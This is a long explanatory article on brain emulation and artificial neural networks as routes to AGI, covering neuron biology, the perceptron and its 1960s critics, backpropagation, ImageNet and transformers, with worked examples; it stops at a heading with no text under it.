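# Brain Emulation and Neural Networks as Routes to Artificial General Intelligence, and the Case Against Them

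## What brain emulation and neural networks are

Whole brain emulation and artificial neural networks are two ways of trying to build an intelligent machine by imitating the brain. A whole brain emulation would be software that copies one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training sets the strengths of the connections, which determine what the program does. Both ideas appeal to people who hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work that people can, including work nobody designed it for. Both also have critics who think the brain is the wrong place to start. Neural networks run today's chatbots, but nobody has yet emulated the brain of a mouse.

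### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and trillions of connections between them. A neuron receives signals through branching fibers called dendrites and sends them out along another fiber called the axon. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next.

Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* describes how one neuron signals another. The sending neuron releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which act on receptors on the next neuron's dendrite. Channels open, ions pass in and out, and the electric charge inside the receiving cell changes. If the change reaches a threshold, that cell sends an electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, down its own axon, which makes the far end release neurotransmitters. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so stronger stimulation may make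 a neuron fire more often, but it doesn't make any one spike bigger.

Synapses also change with use, and this plasticity underlies learning and memory. In one form, the receiving cell adds receptors, so the same amount of neurotransmitter has a larger effect from then on. Other forms weaken synapses, create new ones or remove old ones.

### The artificial unit

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modeled the neuron as a switch. Their model neuron fires when enough of its incoming synapses are active at the same moment, unless any inhibitory synapse is active. They proved that networks of these switches can compute a large class of logical expressions. To illustrate this, they designed a small network that reproduces a sensory illusion in which a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin briefly but cold when it touches for longer.

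Later artificial units added a number, or weight, to each connection:

output = f(w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ − threshold)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and f turns the total into an output. In the simplest version f gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. (Modern networks mostly use functions with graded outputs, because training works better when a small change in a weight makes a small change in the result.)

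A unit with two inputs, A and B, each with weight 0.6, and a threshold of 1 computes "A and B". If both inputs are 1, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the unit outputs 1. If only one is 1, the total is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the unit outputs 0. A third input with a weight of −0.5 would inhibit the unit. With all three inputs at 1, the total would be −0.3 and the unit would output 0.

That is a very simplified picture of a cell, as McCulloch and Pitts knew. They wrote that neither of them took the formal equivalence for a factual explanation. Their calculus assumed a network whose structure never changes, although they regarded real learning as a lasting change in the network. Ordinary modern networks have adjustable weights, but they still leave out the timing of spikes, the many types of cell, and the chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave. One of the main disagreements is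 whether any of these omissions matters for intelligence.

### Training

A network can learn its weights from examples. Suppose the unit above should compute "A or B" instead, and that whenever it wrongly stays off, the weight of each active input goes up by 0.25 and the threshold goes down by 0.25. Show it A alone. It outputs 0 where it should output 1, so A's weight rises to 0.85 and the threshold falls to 0.75. Show it B alone. The total is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, wrong again, so B's weight also rises to 0.85 and the threshold falls to 0.5. The unit now gives the right answer in all four cases. Large networks also learn by correcting errors, but they have billions of weights and use a method called backpropagation to work out how each weight, many layers deep, should change to reduce the error. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, trains mainly by predicting the next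 word in a passage of text. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that doing this well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Engineers choose the arrangement of units, the data and the measure of error, but they don't write the finished weights and can't tell what the weights do just by inspecting them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "AI is grown, more than designed," in a blog post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

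### Symbolic AI, the rival approach

An alternative is symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. For example, a rule might be that if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. Given a list of parents and their children, the program can derive grandparents that nobody typed in, and a person can check every step.

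By 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a program of this kind proving theorems in elementary logic. They later proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system, suitably organized, could be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a brain, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

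*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a history by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, describes two research programs with different pictures of intelligence. The symbolic program took problem solving as its model and used logic, while the brain-modeling program took learning as its model and used statistics. The brain-modeling program started from Donald Hebb's 1949 suggestion that the connection between two neurons gets stronger when they are active together. Frank Rosenblatt, who built a trainable network called the perceptron in the late 1950s, gave the clearest reason for preferring this approach. He thought intelligent behavior would be hard to specify formally, so it would be easier to define a physical system and study what it does than to define the behavior and then design a system to produce it.

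So the disagreement was largely about whether people can state what intelligence consists of. Mathematics did not settle it, since McCulloch and Pitts had already shown that networks of idealized neurons can do logic.

### Three projects that people run together

Phrases like "building an artificial brain" cover at least three projects, with different aims and different tests of success.

Brain emulation means copying a particular brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which would fail this test. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely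 make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. In the web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues list minimum requirements that include nearly all of the brain's neurons, an accurate map of the synapses between them (a connectome), a range of cell types, and activity on the timescale of spikes. The animals they cover range from a worm with about 300 neurons, through the fruit fly with about 140,000 and the mouse with about 70 million, up to humans. As of 2025, meaningful progress was limited to the small ones. They also estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world worked directly on emulation, which matters when comparing its record with that of neural networks.

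Neuroscientists also simulate brain tissue to find out how circuits work, and some hope to test treatments on the simulations. A brain simulation usually means any computer model of brain tissue, whether or not it reproduces behavior. (Zanichelli and colleagues use the term for a model that matches a system's outputs without matching their causes.) A simulation can be good science without doing anything intelligent, and even a very large one need not be a copy of anyone's brain. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computing clusters, as feasibility tests with simplified neurons. But the largest piece of human brain imaged in synaptic detail by 2025 was about a cubic millimeter, so the wiring in those simulations can't have been any real person's.

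People train artificial networks to perform tasks well. On a scale that Zanichelli and colleagues drew up, running from pure simulation to minimal emulation, typical artificial networks sit at or near the simulation end on several counts. For instance, they have only one type of unit and represent time crudely or not at all. This isn't a defect by their builders' standards, because the builders want the network to translate a sentence or prove a theorem and mostly don't mind how it does so.

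The projects help each other. For example, neural networks now trace neurons through microscope images, which makes connectomes much cheaper to produce. But a judgment about one project doesn't apply to the others. A brain simulation that misses its deadline is no evidence against language models, and a successful language model is very little evidence that anyone will soon copy a brain.

### What would count as AGI

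The definition of AGI given at the start, most intellectual work that people can do, is one of many. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it psychologically, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper splits this into ten abilities worth 10% each and uses tests borrowed from human psychology. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025 but now old, scored 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. The choice of definition matters because a machine with those strengths and gaps might do a lot of paid work and still lack the versatility of a well-educated adult.

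*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to any human yardstick, arguing that human abilities aren't truly general either. Some of the confusion comes from treating generality and skill as the same thing. Musser notes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that "we got AGI when we started to have language", which he places several years ago.

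In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also say AGI has arrived. According to Johnson, a writer at their university, they argue that no human is perfect or knows everything, so it makes no sense to demand this of a machine, and that if individual people count as generally intelligent, current language models do too. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this redefines the term. They say that AGI used to mean flexible competence in new situations, and that high scores on tests, which developers can train for, don't establish such competence. They add that similar behavior can come from quite different processes.

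The reply about tests is the stronger of the two. If AGI is defined by what work a machine can do, then how it does the work doesn't matter, but a machine that does well on tests and badly on the job still doesn't meet the definition.

None of this was settled by September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Days earlier, according to the Hindustan Times article *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about what the systems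 can do won't settle the matter, since the same system counts as AGI under one definition but not under another. That seems right for borderline systems, but it's less of a problem for a machine that meets every definition or none.

### Five things that "a flawed route" can mean

People who call brain imitation a flawed route to AGI may be making any of five objections. Each requires different evidence, and answering one often does not answer the others.

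1. It has not worked yet. This is a claim about the record, so it comes with a date and can go out of date. It holds for emulating the brain of any mammal. For neural networks it depends on which definition of AGI the critic has in mind.

2. It cannot work. No run of failures could establish this, and one success would refute it, so it needs an argument from principle, mathematical or philosophical. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is sometimes taken as one. Strictly, it doesn't exclude neural networks, because a network might turn out to be manipulating symbols. It only excludes intelligent networks that do nothing of the kind.

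3. It copies the wrong features. Critics press this from opposite directions. Some say that artificial networks leave out things that matter, such as spikes or chemical signaling. Others say that emulation would laboriously reproduce accidents of biology. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) has a useful distinction for this, between human-like intelligence (thinking by similar processes) and human-level intelligence (thinking as well). A machine could have either without the other.

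4. Another route is faster. This one grants that imitating the brain might work eventually. In the 1960s it looked like a strong objection to neural networks: as Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount, they needed a great deal of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs were already proving theorems. Today it is more of a problem for emulation, and the faster route is neural networks.

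5. Success would be dangerous. Here the critic expects the route to work, or at least thinks it might, so nobody can consistently combine this with the claim that it cannot work. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful", and that this gap matters more as the systems grow more capable. The danger need not be the same for both routes. Some supporters of emulation hope that a machine built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values.

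## The perceptron and the first verdict against neural networks

The belief that neural networks cannot lead to intelligent machines dates largely from a dispute in the 1960s over the perceptron. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, had worked out the theory of the perceptron by late 1957, and the US Office of Naval Research supported the project. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines can and cannot do. Two of the best-known American groups had already left the field by then, although people often say that the book killed it. The theorems also cover much less than their reputation suggests.

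### What Rosenblatt claimed and what the newspapers added

The Navy presented the project to reporters in Washington in July 1958. No perceptron existed yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM 704, a large general-purpose computer. The simulation classified squares at random positions as being on the left or right of its field of view, and it was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reprints this passage with other coverage. The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain. A second Times article, on July 13, had the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said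 George Harrison Was a Woman*.

Rosenblatt's own account that summer was more careful, though not modest. *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (Rosenblatt, 1958) announced a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". In principle, he wrote, it could read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. Translating speech between languages was a stage further off and might need a conventional computer for the grammar. He also imagined automatic pilots and a robot passenger for space exploration. The article does not mention walking, reproduction or consciousness. He warned that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, that practical uses were not close, and that the cost of each unit would first have to fall to a few hundredths of its 1958 level.

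Rosenblatt's evidence concerned much simpler tasks. The theory predicted that a perceptron with two sets of 100 units, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on a figure it had seen before and 85% of the time on a new one. Rosenblatt reported that simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions, but in those experiments a person had to force the right answer during training. Without this forcing, the same perceptron ended up giving one answer to everything. The article's boldest claim, that a machine could do without training, had the least support. It rested on a theorem about a modified design, and simulations of that design were still under way.

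Rosenblatt later complained that the press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The complaint was partly fair, but he himself wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Marshall Yovits, who managed Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the sponsors welcomed the publicity because a government body needs public support.

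### The machine and its learning rule

Rosenblatt's group built the first perceptron machine, the room-sized Mark I, in the late 1950s. It had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid (the "retina"), 512 association units and eight response units. The engineers wired the sensors to the association units at random, with up to 40 connections to each unit, and these connections stayed fixed. Only the weights of the connections from association units to response units changed during learning. Motors adjusted these weights by turning electrical dials.

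Each unit fired when the weighted total of its inputs reached its threshold. For example, an association unit with a threshold of 2 might have connections of +1 from two sensors and −1 from a third. It would fire only when light fell on the first two and not on the third. Each association unit therefore detected some small, arbitrary feature of the picture, and training determined how much each feature counted toward the answer.

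The learning rule for a response unit goes like this:

1. Show a pattern and see whether the unit fires.
2. If the answer is right, change nothing.
3. If the unit stayed off when it should have fired, add a fixed amount to the weight of every active input and lower the threshold by the same amount.
4. If the unit fired when it should have stayed off, subtract that amount from the weight of every active input and raise the threshold.
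5. Go on to the next pattern, and repeat until there are no more errors.

In symbols, the change in weight i is η(t − o)xᵢ, where η is the step size, t the correct output, o the actual output and xᵢ the input. Inactive inputs have xᵢ = 0, so their weights don't change.

The unit that learned "A or B" earlier followed this rule with a step size of 0.25. Its only mistakes were failures to fire, so it never needed step 4. If it starts instead with both weights and the threshold at 0, and a step size of 1, it also fires wrongly when neither input is on. It needs five corrections in all, three of them for firing wrongly.

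Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if some setting of the adjustable weights classifies every training pattern correctly, and every pattern keeps coming up, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever weights it starts with. When such a setting exists, the patterns are called linearly separable. For two inputs, this means that if the four cases are drawn as the corners of a square, a straight line can separate the corners that should give 1 from those that should give 0. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

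The theorem has a short proof. If we treat the threshold as one more weight, on an input that is always on, and reverse the sign of every pattern that should give 0, then a correct set of weights gives a positive total for every pattern. Let w* be a correct set, scaled to length 1, whose total is at least γ for every pattern, and let R be the length of the longest pattern. With a step of 1, each correction adds the misclassified pattern to the current weights w. This increases the dot product of w and w* by at least γ, so after n corrections from a start at zero, the length of w is at least nγ. But the dot product of w and a misclassified pattern is zero or negative, so each correction adds at most R² to the squared length of w. Therefore n²γ² ≤ nR², and n is at most R²/γ². For "A or B", R² is 3 and γ can be as large as 1/3, so the perceptron needs at most 27 corrections.

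Minsky later recalled that he hadn't believed the theorem at first. It turned out to be correct, and he began to worry about what the machine could not do. The theorem doesn't establish whether a correct setting exists for a given task, and it doesn't guarantee right answers on patterns outside the training set. If γ is tiny, training can also take a very long time, even though it is finite.

### Exclusive-or

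The simplest task that breaks the condition is exclusive-or, which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂. A single unit would need all of these:

- Neither input on, so the unit stays off: threshold > 0.
- Only the first on, so it fires: w₁ ≥ threshold.
- Only the second on, so it fires: w₂ ≥ threshold.
- Both on, so it stays off: w₁ + w₂ < threshold.

The second and third lines make w₁ + w₂ at least twice the threshold. Since the threshold is positive, the sum is greater than the threshold, which contradicts the fourth line. No amount of training can help, because no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four lines.

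One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5. It fires when one input is on, because its total is 1, and stays off when both are on, because its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

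These limits were already known in 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to explain the limits of one-layer networks and pointed out that separable functions become vanishingly rare as inputs are added. A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible functions of four. Hawkins knew that more layers would remove the restriction, but also that nobody had found a general way to train them.

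The exclusive-or proof covers a single unit connected directly to the inputs, though it is often mistaken for a proof against Rosenblatt's whole machine. A perceptron also has association units, and one that happens to receive both inputs can do the hidden unit's job. But training doesn't change the association units, so the useful ones must be there from the start. Whether a perceptron can do a harder task depends on how much of the picture an association unit would have to receive.

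### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt had described several of the perceptron's limits himself. Its measure of similarity was how much two figures overlapped on the retina, so training on a square at one side didn't help it recognize a square at the other. He called this limited ability "weak generalization". It is consistent with the left-right demonstration of 1958, since squares on the same side tend to overlap. In a 1962 book he listed fifteen unsolved problems. The two that baffled him most were separating a figure from its background and recognizing relations such as one object being inside another.

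Minsky and Papert turned such complaints into mathematics. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points connected to any one association unit. A perceptron interested them only if its order stayed small as the retina grew, because then it would combine many pieces of local evidence into a global judgment. They wrote that there would be no theory without some such restriction.

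Parity, the question of whether the number of lit points is odd or even, turned out to be the worst possible case. To compute it, a perceptron needs at least one association unit that is connected to all the points on the retina. The proof relies on the fact that parity depends only on how many points are lit, not on which ones. If some perceptron computes parity, then averaging its weights over every rearrangement of the retina gives another perceptron that also computes it, and whose total depends only on t, the number of lit points. If no association unit has more than k connections, this total is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. To get parity right on n points, it has to cross the threshold between t = 0 and t = 1, again between 1 and 2, and so on, n times in all. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n. The Mark I had 400 sensors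 and at most 40 connections per association unit, so no setting of its weights could have computed the parity of its whole retina.

To recognize connectedness, a perceptron must decide whether all the lit points belong to a single figure. The order this requires grows with the retina, and on a 100-by-100 grid some units would have to take in many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert also gave a simpler argument, similar to the exclusive-or proof, for perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small disc of the picture. One example uses three long parallel bars with a short link at each end. Each link can join either the top two bars or the bottom two. If both join the top two, the bottom bar is loose and the figure is disconnected. Moving the left link down connects all three bars, and so does moving the right link instead. Moving both leaves the top bar loose. No association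 unit covers both ends, so each move adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever happens at the other end. The total starts below the threshold and either move alone has to bring it up to the threshold, so both amounts are positive. Making both moves therefore raises the total even higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

They added that an ordinary serial program could test connectedness with very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are no better at these tasks. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception. This argument defends the perceptron quite well as a model of seeing, but less well as a route to general intelligence, because a person who needs to know the number of dots can count them.

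All these theorems are correct, but they cover only machines with one layer of adjustable weights, limited association units and no loops. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks that learn their hidden units. They wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, to carry over to many layers, and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". Many readers took this guess as part of the proof. Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that the mathematical part of the book ignored Rosenblatt's chapters on multilayer machines.

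### Why the field collapsed

By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups were still working on neural networks. Rosenblatt kept working on them until he died in a sailing accident in 1971. Historians and participants have blamed the decline on the mathematics, the competition for money, the computers of the time and the lack of a way to train more than one layer.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University and the group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) both gave up neural networks around 1965 or 1966, before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. Minsky may well have influenced the field before publication, since he had been making his arguments at conferences since the late 1950s and drafts of the book were circulating from about 1965. But the mathematics alone can't have ended this work, because the people who built these machines already knew about exclusive-or, and most of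 them took it as a reason to add layers. Block wrote that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure.

They got stuck when they tried to add layers. When an output unit is wrong in a one-layer network, it's obvious which weights to correct, but in a two-layer network the fault may lie with any of the hidden units. And because the units were all-or-nothing, a small change to a hidden unit's weight usually left the output unchanged, which didn't show whether the change was in the right direction. Widrow tried adjusting whichever first-layer units could most easily fix the answer, and adjusting the second layer only if that failed. This worked in experiments with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but he had no guarantee that it would work in general. He told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and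 that this was probably why he stopped. Nils Nilsson and Charles Rosen of SRI also described failing to train a second layer, and Rosen called the problem "most critical". Rosenblatt had a procedure that passed errors backward through the network, and a proof that it would converge, but his 1962 book still listed an efficient method as an open problem. Backpropagation eventually provided one, but it did not catch on until the 1980s.

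In 1960 Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had found their own learning rule for a single unit. While work on larger networks stalled, Widrow turned to uses of the rule outside neural networks. It could make an antenna less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal, and it later canceled echoes on telephone lines. These applications made the one-unit network a commercial success.

Weak computers made research on neural networks harder. A machine with thousands of motor-driven dials would have been impractically large, and simulation was slow and expensive. But limited computing power is a less convincing explanation for the failure to train small networks. The exclusive-or network above has only five weights and two thresholds, and a computer of 1965 could have run it easily. Researchers lacked a rule for finding the weights. More computing power would have mattered later, when someone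 had to show that a rule that worked on toy problems also worked on real ones.

Money was a motive for the critics. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get funds for bigger machines when "they didn't seem to be going anywhere", and that this was when he and Papert set out to determine what such machines could do. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and that they had thought funds and effort were being wasted. Researchers in symbolic AI were also gaining control of what counted as AI. *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, left out neural networks in 1963 because its editors found the field's progress "barely discernible". At SRI, funding for neural networks was running out, so Rosen's group hired one of Minsky's students to teach them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, and proposed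 building a mobile robot. The group took up to two years to win over the Defense Department's research agency, partly because some of the people it had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

Olazaran, a sociologist of science, concludes that nothing in *Perceptrons* was compelling in itself. In his view, the book came to be seen as a refutation because symbolic AI had won, for reasons that were social. This is a persuasive explanation of why people extended the book's results from single-layer to multilayer networks, which no theorem justified. It's less persuasive about why researchers left the field, because many of those he interviewed say they couldn't train a second layer. Most likely, the training problem drove out the existing groups, and the shortage of money and the book's authority then discouraged others from taking up the work.

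Both sides made exaggerated promises, so these don't explain why only neural networks fell out of favour. Herbert Simon had announced in the 1950s that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", meaning symbolic programs. Symbolic AI soon got a harsh review too, in a 1973 report by the British mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows rapidly as a program is given more of them. Ten facts can be grouped in threes in 120 ways, and a thousand facts in about 166 million. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that this is strikingly close to Minsky and Papert's criticism of perceptrons, which did well on very simple problems and got rapidly worse as the problems got harder. Funding for robotics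 fell sharply in the 1970s, and Shakey, the robot that the SRI group had built after giving up on neural networks, was one of the projects that lost its money.

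## The case that neural networks only needed scale and better training

Connectionism is the view that intelligence arises from networks of simple units that learn. Connectionists attribute the failures of the 1960s to tiny networks, few training examples, and the lack of a way to train more than one layer, rather than to a flaw in the approach. The Mark I perceptron had at most 4,096 weights to adjust. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion.

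The connectionists' best argument is that the brain is a network of cells and is already intelligent, so the remaining task is to build and train a good enough artificial network. *magna alta doctrina*, an essay on the website LessWrong, says connectionists took this argument seriously enough to follow futurists such as Hans Moravec, who predicted decades ahead that hardware would be the main constraint. By 1989 several people had also removed one worry by proving that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, if it has enough units. The proofs don't establish how many units are enough, or whether training will find the right weights.

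Training improved in the 1980s, while data and computing power caught up only around 2012, so it's possible to see roughly what each contributed.

### Backpropagation in a tiny network

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularized backpropagation, the method that made hidden units trainable. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had worked on applying it to networks in the 1970s.

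Backpropagation needs units with graded outputs. Rumelhart's group used a smooth curve, output = 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which gives 0.5 when the total input is 0 and approaches 1 as the total grows. Its slope is output × (1 − output).

A network with two inputs, two hidden units A and B, and one output unit is being trained on exclusive-or. In one training example, both inputs are on, so the right answer is 0. A starts with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 from the two inputs, B starts with −0.5 and 0.5, and both have a threshold of 0. The output unit has a weight of 2 from A, a weight of −1 from B, and a threshold of 0.5.

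1. Run the network forward. A and B each have a total of 0, so each gives 0.5. The output unit's total is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it gives 0.5 as well. The error, defined as half the squared difference from the right answer, is 0.125.
2. Find how the error depends on the output unit's total. The difference from the right answer is 0.5 and the slope of the curve is 0.25, so the error rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.
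3. Multiply that rate by the signal on each connection into the output unit. Both signals are 0.5, so both weights get 0.0625.
4. Pass the rate back to the hidden units. A acts through a weight of 2 and its own slope is 0.25, so its rate is 0.125 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.0625. B acts through a weight of −1, so its rate is −0.03125. A's output should therefore fall, and B's should rise.
5. Multiply each hidden unit's rate by its inputs. Both inputs are 1, so A's two incoming weights get 0.0625 each and B's get −0.03125 each.
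6. Subtract these numbers from the weights, scaled by a step size (here 1). The weight from A drops from 2 to 1.9375, for example. Thresholds move the other way: the output unit's rises by 0.125, A's rises by 0.0625 and B's falls by 0.03125.

On the next forward pass, the network outputs about 0.42 instead of 0.5, and the error falls to 0.090. Training repeats this process many times over all four patterns.

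Widrow and the SRI group had been missing Step 4, which calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. It also takes far less computation than nudging one weight at a time and checking whether the error fell, which would take a billion trial runs for a billion weights. Backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few forward passes.

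### The revival of 1986

Rumelhart and colleagues gave two main demonstrations. In one, a network with six inputs and only two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of ons and offs was symmetrical. The other used 104 facts, such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer", from two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. After training on 100 of the facts, the network got the other four right. Its inputs did not include anyone's generation or nationality, but one hidden unit had come to encode which generation a person belonged to and another whether the person was English or Italian. Rosenblatt's association units could not learn such features because they were fixed.

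The obvious worry was that training might get stuck at a setting that no small change could improve, even though much better settings existed elsewhere. The 1986 paper acknowledged this problem but reported it only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections gave training a way around it. This was an early sign that size helps a network train, as well as increasing what it can represent. Theoretical support took decades to arrive. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proved that training can minimize the error on the training examples if the layers are wide enough, but still described the theory of many-layered networks as somewhat unsettled.

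In *One AI or Many?*, Seymour Papert (1988) rejected the connectionist explanation that more powerful computers and new learning methods had brought neural networks back, writing "I don't believe it." He pointed out that the influential demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". One network had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or. Papert attributed the revival to a cultural turn toward biology and holistic thinking.

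He was right that the scale of the computers doesn't explain the 1986 revival, since the groups of the 1960s had mainly lacked a way to train hidden layers. But a training method that worked, and that other people could easily try, seems enough to explain the renewed interest without a change in the culture.

### Why the field declined again

The second wave lasted about a decade. Léon Bottou, who worked on neural networks through this period, later wrote the foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*. He writes on his web page about that *Foreword* (2017) that neural network research "died again, only to reappear two decades later" as deep learning. The research never stopped completely, and in the 1990s banks used networks designed by Yann LeCun to read handwritten checks. But according to *magna alta doctrina*, textbooks came to treat neural networks as one unpromising tool among many.

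One cause was that backpropagation worked badly in deep networks. Each step back through a layer multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of a unit's activation function, which for the logistic curve is never more than 0.25. With weights of about 1, ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size, so the early layers hardly learn. Large weights can make the signal grow instead. If every weight is 8 and every slope is 0.25, the signal doubles at each layer and is about a thousand times its original size after ten. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed the shrinking signal in 1991, but his analysis didn't immediately lead to a solution.

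Researchers also had less and less reason to persist with neural networks. Labeled datasets were small, computers took days or weeks to train a modest network, and a rival method, the support vector machine, often did as well or better on small datasets. Its training was also guaranteed to find the best solution to its own optimization problem, so it was a sensible choice for someone with a few thousand examples in 1998.

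Researchers found several fixes over the next two decades. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a function that passes positive totals through unchanged, so its slope is 1 for those totals. Better starting weights also kept signals at a reasonable size. In 2015 a Microsoft team introduced residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. The input also passes straight through, which gives the error signal a direct path back, and the team trained a network with 152 layers. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) found that several popular fixes did not generally solve the problem of growing signals, but that residual networks avoid it.

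### ImageNet and the transformer

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers at Princeton and Stanford built to give vision programs much more training data. Its annual competition provided about 1.2 million pictures for training, in 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses for each test picture and scored an error if none was right. The best error rate in 2011 was 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 residual networks had reached 3.6%.

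AlexNet's result is the best single piece of evidence for the connectionist explanation, because its basic design was old. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, and LeCun had trained such networks with backpropagation in 1989. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Its designers thought they could improve the results just by waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets. The other teams had the same pictures, so data alone doesn't explain AlexNet's lead. Newer training methods also contributed, such as switching off random units during training to keep the network from relying too much on any of them.

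Language needed a bigger change of design. The leading networks of the mid-2010s read a passage one word at a time and carried a summary forward. This made training slow, and information from far back was easily lost. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, which lets every position in a passage draw directly on others. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of the words that word can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. During training it can do this for all positions at once, which suits graphics cards well.

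Design matters as well as scale, because some designs make much better use of size than others. When OpenAI researchers compared transformers with an older design in 2020, the older one predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did, but it stopped improving further in, where transformers could use more of the context.

### The prediction that networks would not scale

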